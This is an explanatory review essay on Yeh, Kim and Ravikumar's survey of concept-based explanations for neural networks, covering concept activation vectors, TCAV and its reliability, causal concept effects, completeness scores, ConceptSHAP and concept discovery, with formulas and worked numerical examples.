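# Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar on Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks

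## What does the chapter argue, and what does it call a concept?

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. It explains a neural network's behaviour using properties that people already have words for, such as "striped" or "curly". In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar surveyed the branch while it was still young. Their survey is chapter 15 (pages 337–352) of Hitzler and Sarker's *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence: The State of the Art* (2022), volume 342 of the IOS Press series Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence and Applications.

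Neuro-symbolic research tries to combine neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic methods, which operate on explicit, meaningful symbols. Concepts are an obvious way to connect the two. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that once people know which concepts a network uses, a reasoning program can reason with those concepts or use them to help correct the network.

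The three authors were partly reviewing their own work. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), with Been Kim of Google Brain as first author, introduced the kind of concept vector at the centre of the chapter and TCAV, a test that uses it. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019), Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar, both of Carnegie Mellon University, worked with Kim and three researchers from Google Cloud AI to examine when a set of such vectors is enough to account for a model's output. Kim also helped develop several of the other methods under review. The chapter is still fairly frank about what the methods cannot do.

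The chapter argues that most explanations of neural networks require people to think in the network's terms, meaning raw inputs and training data, and that explanations should instead describe the network in people's terms.

### Layers, activations and gradients

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, and outputs one score for each class it can recognise, such as "zebra" or "horse". It computes these scores in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, using weights fixed by training, and passes on its own list of numbers. The list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's activation.

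These lists can be long. Yeh and colleagues use the image classifier VGG-16 as an illustration. Its fifth convolutional layer turns one picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 7 × 7 × 512 numbers, or 25,088. If we treat each list as the coordinates of a point, every picture has a place in a space of 25,088 dimensions, and we can ask which pictures are near each other.

A gradient measures how sensitive one number is to small changes in another. If raising the brightness of one pixel by 0.01 raises the "zebra" score by 0.02, the gradient of that score with respect to that pixel is 2. Software can compute the gradient for every pixel in one sweep backwards through the network. It can also stop partway and compute how the score responds to each number in a middle layer, which TCAV requires.

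### Explanations at the wrong level

A person can read some models, such as small decision trees, directly, but a deep network needs a post-hoc explanation, which is made after training without changing the model. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar sort these explanations into three overlapping families.

Feature-based explanations attribute the output to parts of the input. A researcher might slide a grey patch across a photograph and record how far the "zebra" score falls at each position. A saliency map uses gradients to colour each pixel by its effect on the score. Example-based explanations attribute the output to training data, such as the few photographs that did most to make the model label this animal a zebra. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have changed the output, such as a small change to the photograph that would have turned "zebra" into "horse".

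The complaint against these methods concerns their level of abstraction. A saliency map may highlight a zebra's flank, but the flank is striped, black and white, and curved, and the map doesn't show which of these mattered. Kim and colleagues had already made this point with cats. If the ears are brighter in one cat's saliency map than in another's, the two maps don't establish how important ears are to the class "cat", because each describes a single picture and the user has no way to ask about ears in particular. Kim and colleagues also cited a more damaging result, that saliency maps from networks with randomised weights can look much like maps from the trained network.

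The chapter makes a stronger case against explanations based on pixels than against those based on training examples. Its one illustration of the problem concerns pixels, and it describes human concepts loosely as groupings of similar examples, so an explanation by examples is already much of the way to being a conceptual one. The chapter proposes changing the unit of explanation to concepts while keeping the older techniques. Feature-based methods can assign importance to concepts by treating them as features, clusters of influential training examples can serve as candidate concepts, and asking which concept to alter gives a counterfactual explanation.

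### A concept as a vector

Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar describe their definition of a concept as loose. A concept is a vector that "represents" the activations of the inputs relevant to it. This ties a concept to one model and one layer, so "striped" has different vectors in the fourth and fifth layers of VGG-16, and others in every other network.

That is far from the ordinary meaning. In cognitive science, a concept is standardly a mental representation that lets people sort things into categories, supports generalisation and communication, and stays stable from one person to the next. Shani (2026) adopts this usage in *From Found to Designed*. Usage also varies within the explanation literature. According to *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024), the most common definition is a notion that natural language can describe, but others treat a concept as a meaningful region of an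 image, and work on symbolic AI treats it as a logical predicate.

A newer paper, *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026), defines a concept as a function that gives each input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The vector is then part of a method for estimating that function from a model's activations. This definition seems better because it separates the property from its representation in the network, which lets us say that a vector has captured its concept badly. The chapter's wording blurs this distinction, although Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar clearly recognise that a vector can fail to capture its concept.

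The chapter's main formal version of the idea is the concept activation vector, or CAV, of Kim and colleagues. To get a CAV for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of counterexamples, usually random pictures. The pictures don't have to come from the model's training data, and the model doesn't have to have been trained with "striped" as a label. For some experiments, Kim and colleagues used about 30 images from a search engine. The analyst then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer.

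Next comes a linear classifier, a simple program that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary. In two dimensions the boundary is a line, in three a plane, and in more a hyperplane. The CAV is the normal to that boundary: the direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped side. In symbols, with $f^{[\ell]}(x_j)$ for the activation of picture $x_j$ at layer $\ell$, and $y_j$ equal to 1 for striped pictures and 0 for the rest,

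$$c = \arg\min_{c'} \min_{b} \sum_{j=1}^{n} L\big(y_j,\; f^{[\ell]}(x_j)\cdot c' + b\big).$$

Here $L$ is a penalty for wrong answers and $b$ shifts the boundary. The formula gives the direction $c$ that separates the two groups with the least total penalty.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and striped images cluster at (3, 1) while the others cluster at (1, 1). The groups differ only in the first number, so the natural boundary is the vertical line where that number equals 2. The CAV is the direction at right angles to this line, towards the stripes, which is (1, 0). With $b = -2$, a striped image scores 3 − 2 = 1 and an ordinary one scores 1 − 2 = −1. A new image at (2.6, 4) scores 0.6 and counts as striped, since the second number doesn't affect the score.

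If the striped images stay where they are and the counterexamples move to (1, 3), the best boundary tilts and the CAV becomes about (0.71, −0.71). A CAV always depends on what the concept is contrasted with, so different counterexamples give a different vector for the same concept. Kim and colleagues use this dependence in what they call relative CAVs. The vectors for brown hair and black hair point in similar directions, so an analyst tells them apart by training the classifier on one against the other. To contrast stripes with other textures, the analyst uses dotted and meshed images as counterexamples.

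A 2018 method by Bolei Zhou and colleagues, which the chapter presents alongside the CAV, takes the same approach. They fit concept vectors at the second-to-last layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of the activations, and then rewrite the weights for a class as a mixture of a few concept vectors. The weights for "zebra" might be roughly 0.6 of "striped" plus 0.3 of "four-legged". The amounts can't be negative, since people struggle to interpret "minus 0.3 of striped", and most of them must be zero. CAVs work at any layer, but they don't break down a class's weights into concepts this way.

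Kim and colleagues warn that the recipe yields a CAV even from a random set of pictures. In a space with thousands of dimensions and only a few dozen points, a flat boundary can almost always separate the points, however they are labeled. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that all 148 concepts it tested were perfectly separable in the training examples, and it attributes this to the same surplus of dimensions over examples. Separating the training pictures perfectly is therefore very weak evidence that the network has anything like the concept.

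### The assumption that concepts are straight

All of this assumes that a concept is a direction in activation space, so that a step along (1, 0) means "more striped" wherever the step begins. In the completeness paper, Yeh and colleagues discuss a slightly more general version. They say it is a "common implicit assumption" of the field that concepts lie in low-dimensional subspaces of the activations.

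There was some evidence for it. Researchers had found that in word vectors, the step from "queen" to "king" roughly matches the step from "woman" to "man", and others had shown that simple linear classifiers could find meaningful directions in image networks. However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one.

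Their survey is also a good guide to the current evidence on the assumption. The strong form, that networks represent every feature as a direction, is false. Two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week in a circle, where no single direction can mean "a day later" because Sunday leads back to Monday. The weak form, that networks represent some features as directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute. One experiment in the survey shows how much the results can depend on which feature researchers look for. Researchers trained a language model on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the board from its activations with linear classifiers. The classifiers were 62–75% accurate at identifying whether a piece was black or white, but 99% accurate at identifying whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

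Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity needs to specify the model, layer, feature and data. A CAV specifies all four, so the assumption can be checked one concept at a time, which is easier than defending it in general. However, most of their evidence comes from language models, and the chapter deals mainly with images. For vision, *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) reports that linear classifiers can separate the values of many concepts in modern models, but that this does not guarantee one consistent direction along which to change them. A linear classifier could separate the clusters at (3, 1) and (1, 1), for example, whatever happened elsewhere in the space.

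One response is to use concept activation regions, which Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed in 2022 and which replace the flat boundary of the classifier with a curved one. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that the ordinary CAV is the special case in which the boundary is flat. This flat version is still in common use. For example, *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, a November 2026 paper on models that handle both images and text, starts by treating concepts as linear directions.

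### Models with concepts inside them

Concepts can instead be built into a network from the start, which makes it what the chapter calls self-interpretable. One kind of self-interpretable network classifies an image by comparing patches of it with representative patches from the training set. Another is the concept bottleneck model, from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which Kim also co-wrote. The model first predicts a list of named concepts from an x-ray, such as whether there is a bone spur, and then predicts the severity of arthritis from that list alone. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spur can change that entry and see the new prediction.

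Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar credit these models with avoiding the linearity assumption. The design does avoid it, since each concept has its own place in the network and nobody has to search for a direction. But many bottleneck models used in practice still rely on linearity. As Lee, Lanza and Wermter describe them, their concept layer is a linear function of features from a network someone else trained earlier, so each concept again corresponds to a direction in those features.

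In the experiments of *Concept Bottleneck Models*, these models were about as accurate as standard models on both tasks, and on the arthritis task one version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard model. But *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, points out that accuracy drops when the list of concepts leaves out something the task requires, and that early versions needed a concept label for every training example, which few real datasets have. The concepts a model learns also may not match their names. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

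A built-in concept cannot explain a model that lacks one, though, and for the chapter's purpose this is the decisive drawback. Someone who wanted to explain an existing classifier would have to train a different one, and the explanation would apply only to the new classifier. The chapter therefore gives most of its space to vectors that an analyst can extract after training, which have to be tested in several ways. The derivation of (1, 0) does not show that the "zebra" score depends on that vector. TCAV tests this by counting how many zebra pictures gain in score after a small step along the vector. Even if most do, "striped" may be a minor part of what the model uses, so the chapter also tests whether a whole set of concepts is sufficient by measuring how much of the model's accuracy the set can recover. It also considers whether a vector makes sense to the people who read it, which calculations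 on activations cannot establish alone.

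## Does a high TCAV score show that a model relies on a concept?

A high TCAV score does not by itself show that a model relies on a concept. It shows that, for most images of a class, a small step along one particular vector raises the model's score for that class. This amounts to reliance on a concept only if the vector represents that concept and not something that tends to accompany it. The TCAV score should also be about the same when another analyst repeats the work, and neither condition is safe to assume.

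### Counting small steps

In *TCAV*, an early version of the paper that introduced CAVs, Kim, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) took a large step by adding the whole vector to each image's activation. They then ran the rest of the network on the result and counted how many images it rated as more zebra-like than before. They called this "a bit ad-hoc", partly because the vector's length can depend on how the analyst trained it.

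The final version uses an infinitely small step instead. Write $h_k$ for the part of the network that turns the activation at layer $\ell$ into a score for class $k$. The sensitivity of that score to the concept, for one image $x$, is

$$S_{c,k,\ell}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k\big(f^{[\ell]}(x) + \varepsilon c\big) - h_k\big(f^{[\ell]}(x)\big)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_k\big(f^{[\ell]}(x)\big)\cdot c.$$

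This is a directional derivative, the slope of the class score in the direction $c$. Software computes it by multiplying the gradient at the layer by the CAV, entry by entry, and adding the results. With the earlier CAV of (1, 0) and a gradient of (0.5, −2), the sensitivity is 0.5 × 1 + (−2) × 0 = 0.5.

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images, $X_k$, for which this number is positive:

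$$\text{TCAV}_{c,k,\ell} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{c,k,\ell}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

Suppose four zebra images have sensitivities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 3/4. It would still be 3/4 if the first sensitivity were 50 or 0.0005. A score near 1 therefore means the effect is nearly always positive, but it could be tiny. Zeros count the same as negatives, so a concept that makes no difference scores 0, as does one that always counts against the class.

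At some layers, even the fraction is less informative than it looks. In many image networks, the last step is a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient is the same for every image. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that the score from a single CAV at such a layer can only be 0 or 1. A reported 0.9 there has to be an average over several CAVs. It reflects how often the retrained CAVs gave the same score and gives no information about differences among the zebra images.

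A CAV made from random pictures also gets a TCAV score, so Kim and colleagues retrain each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random counterexamples, and test whether the scores differ significantly from 0.5. They use 0.5 because a meaningless direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but the test eliminated it. Yeh and colleagues describe comparing the scores with those of CAVs made from random pictures instead, which doesn't assume that meaningless directions average 0.5.

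TCAV's significance test only guards against chance. With 500 runs, an average score of 0.52 might pass, and so would a vector that picks up the wrong concept every time.

### The caption experiment

To test whether TCAV scores track what a network uses, researchers need a network for which they already know what it uses. To create such networks, Kim and colleagues wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They then trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different amount of caption noise. With no noise, every cab photograph had the word "cab" at the bottom. At 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being a random word such as "rabbit" instead. A network could learn to classify from the picture, the caption or both.

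They measured each network's accuracy on images without captions as an approximate ground truth. High accuracy meant the network could use the picture. They then made one CAV from each class's images and another from its captions with the other pixels shuffled.

The TCAV scores matched the networks' accuracy without captions fairly well. For cabs, all four networks stayed accurate without captions, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise, and so did the picture's TCAV score. This is decent evidence, but the case was easy because the two candidate concepts were very different and the experimenters controlled how often they appeared together. Accuracy without captions is also a rough measure of what a network relies on, since a network that does well without captions may still use them when they are there.

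Kim and colleagues also asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read saliency maps of these networks. Each person did six tasks on one network, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task they looked at four images with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on 10-point scales, and said how confident they were. Their ratings identified the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

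Yeh and colleagues describe this study differently from the 2018 paper. They write that 52% of users identified what the model depended on from saliency maps, and that users were "almost always" right when given TCAV scores. But the 52% is a share of judgements, not users, and the 2018 paper reports no test in which people read TCAV scores. It compares the scores themselves with the approximate ground truth. They may have reported that comparison as a result about people. The experiment in the 2018 paper shows that these saliency maps misled readers and that TCAV scores were roughly accurate, but it doesn't show how well people would have understood the scores.

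The paper also describes a more realistic case, though one without a known answer. A network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores. At level 1, aneurysms also scored fairly high, although they indicate a more advanced stage. This fitted a known error, since the network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would want to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at level 1. The score therefore suggested a plausible cause of the error, but confirming it would have taken a further experiment.

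### Would the same analysis give the same score?

An analyst has to choose the layer at which to compute a TCAV score, and the choice can reverse the result. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Explaining Explainability* using Elements, a set of computer-generated images of coloured, textured shapes. They controlled what defined each class. In a network trained to recognise solid red squares, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Linear classifiers could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer, so information about crosses was still present when the influence changed sign. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, "striped" appeared to make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely at a late layer but to make no difference at earlier ones.

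To measure how common such disagreement is, they scored each pair of concept and class from 0, when the layers split evenly on the direction of the influence, to 1, when all the layers agreed. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of 16 concepts and 6 classes in ResNet-50. Only 5.5% and 2.1% of the pairs, respectively, were even splits, but 23% and 14% scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

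Poor training alone doesn't explain this. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two CAVs at different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the part of the network between those layers is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly along the first CAV. Real networks are unlikely to have this form. The researchers suspect that the vectors at different layers capture different aspects of the same concept.

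Aslam and colleagues are more optimistic about the last few layers. They attribute much of the variation between runs to the usual linear classifier, a support vector machine, and replace it with SignalCAV, a formula based on how the activations vary with the concept label. Across four kinds of network and five datasets, SignalCAV made the scores steadier, and the final layers largely agreed. They measure agreement as 1 minus the average difference between two layers' scores, and it stayed mostly above 0.75 for up to four layers before the second-to-last. Even so, two layers' scores could differ by nearly 0.25 on average, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 1.

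One might hope that a larger set of examples would remove the rest of the variation. It does steady the vector: the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, explain why the score may not settle down with it. They model the measured sensitivity of one image as a true value $\mu$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The chance that it comes out positive is then

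$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, 100 examples give the correct sign 84% of the time and 10,000 practically always do. If $\mu$ is 0, the chance is 50% however large $N$ gets. The measured sensitivity moves closer and closer to zero, but TCAV records only which side of zero it is on.

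Averaging over many zebra images may not help much, because they all share the same CAV. If only a weighted sum follows the layer, any change in the CAV that flips the sign of one image's directional derivative flips it for every image.

Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, which is near 0 or 1 for large sensitivities and near 1/2 for small ones. As $\alpha$ grows, this approaches ordinary TCAV. For a whole class, they recommend training a single CAV on every example, dividing each image's sensitivity by its estimated standard error, applying $\Phi$, and averaging the results. If each standard error in the four-zebra example is 0.2, this soft score is 0.77. If a rerun changed the last sensitivity from −0.1 to 0.1, the ordinary score would rise from 0.75 to 1, and the soft score would rise to 0.86.

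With this scaling, each image's contribution can be read as the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given no prior opinion either way. The scaling is an improvement, but scores for neutral concepts are still unstable. If an image's true sensitivity is exactly zero, its contribution is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 on each rerun, so its variance is 1/12, down from 1/4. A fixed $\alpha$ would let the variance shrink towards zero as examples are added, but the contribution could no longer be read as that probability.

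### What else the vector carries

A perfectly repeatable TCAV score can still reflect a concept other than the one it is labelled with. Nicolson and colleagues showed that this can happen when concepts are entangled, meaning that a vector labelled with one concept also encodes another. They trained one network on Elements images in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. The class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and triangles. Those were the only concepts with high TCAV scores across several layers of the first network, but "red" also had a high score in the second.

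The second network probably wasn't using redness, because it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images. Colour could still have made a small contribution, but a simpler explanation is that the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become similar, so a step towards "red" was partly a step towards "triangle". Nicolson and colleagues also found that concepts that exclude each other tend to have CAVs pointing in opposing directions, so a step towards "red" is also partly a step away from "blue" and "green".

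A CAV can encode position in the same way. If the example pictures all have stripes on the left, the CAV represents "stripes on the left". Analysts can do this deliberately to test whether a network treats a concept differently in different parts of the image. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, the left-hand versions of "striped" and "triangle" scored high, while the right-hand versions often scored no differently from random vectors.

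Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking that the similarities between related CAVs make sense, and mapping how much of a CAV's length comes from each part of the image. They tried this on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. When they used random skin images as counterexamples, the CAVs for clinical features were only 50–65% accurate, hardly better than guessing. They had to use images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature instead, and they found that the choice of counterexamples substantially changed what a CAV meant.

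These checks catch some bad vectors, but they cannot show whether a model uses a concept when that concept and another nearly always occur together. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output depends only on an animal's colour. Cats and dogs are equally common in the dataset, but 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. Suppose the layer under study retains only colour information. A linear classifier trained there to separate cats from dogs can only sort them by colour, and it will be right 90% of the time. The resulting CAV for "cat" therefore points towards white animals of either species. If whiteness raises the model's output, the TCAV score for "cat" is 1.

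Yeh and colleagues conclude that TCAV captures only an association between concept and prediction. That is slightly unfair, since taking a small step along the concept vector is an intervention on the network, and it changes the output. The association arises earlier, when the analyst names the vector after the example pictures used to find it.

Their alternative is the causal concept effect, or CaCE, which changes the concept in the input:

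$$\text{CaCE}(c, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \mid do(c = 1))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \mid do(c = 0))\big].$$

The *do* means setting the concept to present or absent, rather than selecting images that already have or lack it. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for white animals and 0.1 for black ones, and 90% of the cats but only 10% of the dogs in the photographs are white. The average output is then 0.82 for cats and 0.18 for dogs, a difference of 0.64. But turning each dog into a cat of the same colour doesn't change the output, so the CaCE of "cat" is 0.

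That answer depends on being able to change the species without changing the colour. Rendering software can do this. For ordinary photographs, the usual substitute is a generative model that produces images with or without the concept, but a model trained on these same photographs could learn that cats are white and reproduce the correlation. CaCE better defines what TCAV users generally want to know, but it is much harder to measure.

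### Auditing without interventions

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, try to get closer to answering this question from observational data. TCAV tests one concept at a time, as do linear probes, which are linear classifiers scored on how well they can predict a concept from a layer's activations. ICON takes all the labelled concepts together, along with the outcome the model is predicting, and measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains given the others. When two explain some of the same variation, ICON assigns the shared part to the stronger contributor. It reports the variation that none of them explains as a separate share.

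Their most telling test used a concept that the model could not have learned. They trained a version of VGG-16 on skin-cancer photographs without a microscope artifact, a lens-like mark that they could add to images. They then audited the model on nine sets of photographs in which the artifact's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The artifact's importance should have been zero in every set. ICON's estimate was below 1% in the last two layers every time. The linear probe's estimate rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total across all concepts, and the CAV-based scores stayed high and fluctuated.

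A second test used a timestamp that no model had seen in training but that was correlated with the microscope artifact in the audit images. ICON again stayed below 1%. Scores from ordinary CAVs ranged from 0.5% to 11%, while those from SignalCAVs stayed at about 9%. Aslam and colleagues recommend SignalCAVs for their stability, but here they gave a consistently wrong score.

A method could pass both tests by giving everything a low score, but ICON also found the artifact when models had learned it. Across ten models trained with the artifact in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, its share at the output rose from about 0 to 43%. The clean model and the model trained with the artifact in 40% of those images both encoded it in early layers, because it was in the picture, but only the second still encoded it near the output. In simulations with known answers, ICON's error was clearly lower than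 that of seven other methods at the two internal layers tested, though one standard regression measure was slightly better at the output.

Like CAVs, ICON assumes that concepts are linear, and it can't find a concept that nobody has labelled. A large unexplained share might mean that a concept is missing or that the network encodes a listed one nonlinearly, but ICON doesn't show which. Because ICON gives shared variation to the stronger contributor, it could also give too little credit to a concept that the model does use if that concept overlaps heavily with another.

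Because the method is observational, Rane and colleagues advise confirming its results with targeted tests. In one of their cases, a network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, against 50% by chance, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When they retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%.

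## When are the concepts enough to explain the model?

A TCAV score, even a completely trustworthy one, measures the importance of only one concept. Ten concepts could all have high scores while the most important one is missing from the list. Yeh and colleagues proposed the completeness score to detect such omissions by measuring how much of a model's accuracy a whole set of concepts can account for.

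### Accuracy from concepts alone

The calculation replaces each activation with a shorter list of concept scores. In the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-16, an activation has 25,088 numbers, in 49 groups of 512, and each group describes one patch of the picture. The analyst multiplies a patch's 512 numbers by a concept vector, entry by entry, and adds the results to get the patch's score for that concept. With ten concepts, the 49 patches have 490 scores in total.

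The analyst then trains a small network, $g$, to turn the concept scores back into a full set of activations. The rest of the original network, $h$, classifies the result. The completeness score is

$$\eta(c_1,\dots,c_m) = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_k h_k(g(v_c(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_k f_k(x)\big] - a_r}.$$

Here $v_c(x)$ is the list of concept scores for input $x$, $y$ is the correct label, $f_k(x)$ is the original model's score for class $k$, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The "sup" means $g$ should be the best possible network. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a two-layer network. They also set low concept scores to zero and rescale the rest, which the chapter's simpler version leaves out.

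Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and the best $g$ reaches 82%. The completeness score is (0.82 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.9.

The formula counts correct labels, so this score doesn't show that the concepts reproduce 90% of the model's outputs. The model and the concept-based version can be right about different pictures. Out of 100 pictures, the model gets 90 right and the concept-based version gets 82, so both must be right on at least 72. They could disagree on all of the other 28, with only the model right on 18 and only the concept-based version right on 10. The score can exceed 1 if the concept-based version is more accurate than the model.

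Yeh and colleagues acknowledge in the chapter that the numerator is the accuracy of the best possible classifier using only the concept scores. A flexible $g$ can work out the class from those scores, then produce activations that make $h$ output it. Completeness therefore measures whether the concept scores contain enough information to predict the label. It doesn't show that the model uses this information in the same way, and, unlike ICON's unexplained share, it ignores variation in the activations that is unrelated to the label.

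### Concepts that matter only together

The main argument for scoring whole sets of concepts comes from XOR, or "exclusive or". In this example, two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Someone who knows only one of the features can do no better than guess the output. So each concept alone has a completeness of 0, but the pair has a completeness of 1.

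TCAV misses this. A smooth formula that gives the right XOR answers is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, whose slope in the direction of $x_1$ is $1 - 2x_2$. The inputs with output 1 are (1, 0), where the slope is +1, and (0, 1), where it is −1. Half the slopes are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5, its neutral value, though the model can't do without either concept. (A different formula with the same answers at the four inputs could have other slopes, and so another score.)

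A reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues called the XOR example more pathological than typical, since a subset of concepts usually carries partial information. That seems right. The example proves that concepts can matter only in combination, but not how often they do.

To divide the completeness of a set among its members, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. The ConceptSHAP value of concept $c_i$ in a set $C$ of $m$ concepts is

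$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big].$$

ConceptSHAP scores a concept $c_i$ by how much completeness rises when $c_i$ is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the concepts one at a time. With XOR, whichever concept comes first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each gets 0.5.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four axioms, which Yeh and colleagues adapt to concepts:

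- Efficiency: the values add up to the completeness of the whole set.
- Symmetry: two concepts that always make the same difference get the same value.
- Dummy: a concept that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Additivity: if two completeness measures are added together, so are each concept's values.

These axioms make ConceptSHAP a fair division of completeness, but its values don't show whether a concept is dispensable. Suppose two concepts are exact duplicates and either one is enough for full completeness. Whichever comes first adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each again gets 0.5. Removing one duplicate leaves completeness at 1, whereas removing one XOR concept reduces it to 0, even though the ConceptSHAP values are identical. To check whether a concept is dispensable, an analyst has to recompute completeness without it.

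Calculating the values exactly also takes a lot of computation. A set of 53 concepts has about nine quadrillion subsets, and each would in principle need its own $g$. Yeh and colleagues estimate the values by regression instead.

### Finding concepts without labels

If the completeness score is low, someone has to think of more concepts and collect examples of them. Concept discovery is meant to automate this step. ACE, which Amirata Ghorbani, Kim and two colleagues published in 2019, cuts images into segments of similar pixels and groups the segments with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A cluster might contain wheels or patches of sky. ACE then uses TCAV scores to select the clusters that are relevant to a class. TCAV scores don't measure whether a set of concepts is sufficient to explain the model, so the selected clusters may all be relevant but still not be enough.

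Yeh and colleagues search for a sufficient set directly. They start with $m$ unknown vectors and adjust them, together with $g$, to raise the probability that $h$ gives to the correct class when it works from the concept scores. The original network stays fixed. This alone would favour any vectors that happened to be predictive, so they add a second term to the objective:

$$R(c) = \frac{\lambda_1}{mK}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{x \in T_k} \phi(x)\cdot c_k \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} c_j \cdot c_k.$$

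$T_k$ contains the $K$ patches whose activations $\phi(x)$ are closest to concept $c_k$. The first part of the formula rewards concepts that lie close to their nearest patches, so that a person can see what those patches have in common. The second part penalises concepts that point in similar directions. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each part.

Yeh and colleagues also describe DISSECT, a method that trains a generative model to alter a single concept in an image until the classifier's output reaches a chosen value. They describe a tool that shows users random directions in activation space, too. Users can rotate these directions and name any that make sense to them.

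### Shapes, animals and film reviews

The clearest test of the completeness method used computer-generated images for which Yeh and colleagues knew the right concepts. Each image contained up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours and had 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended only on the first five shapes. For instance, one label was "yes" if the image contained both shapes 2 and 3, or both shapes 4 and 5. A network trained on 48,000 of these images reached an accuracy of 0.999.

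Five discovery methods then each produced five concepts. Twenty graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning looked at the ten nearest patches for each concept and picked the shape the patches had in common. Each student judged two methods, so each method had eight judges. All eight who saw the new method's patches identified all five relevant shapes. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, came second with an average of 3.875 shapes. K-means averaged 3.75, and two versions of ACE averaged 3.0 and 2.75.

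People mostly agreed with each other about what the patches showed, even for the weaker methods. For ACE, on average, more than 4.6 of a person's five answers matched the most common answer. ACE's concepts were therefore readable, but some repeated a shape or showed an irrelevant one. This is good evidence that optimising for completeness helps find the right concepts, at least when the analyst asks for the right number of them, as the researchers did here.

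For real photographs, they used Animals with Attributes, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, and a network with 90% accuracy. They asked for 70 concepts and removed near-duplicates, which left 53. One concept, whose nearest patches showed grass, mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another concept's nearest patches showed oval heads with large dark eyes. The set was more complete than the sets from rival methods, and much more complete than a set found without the completeness term.

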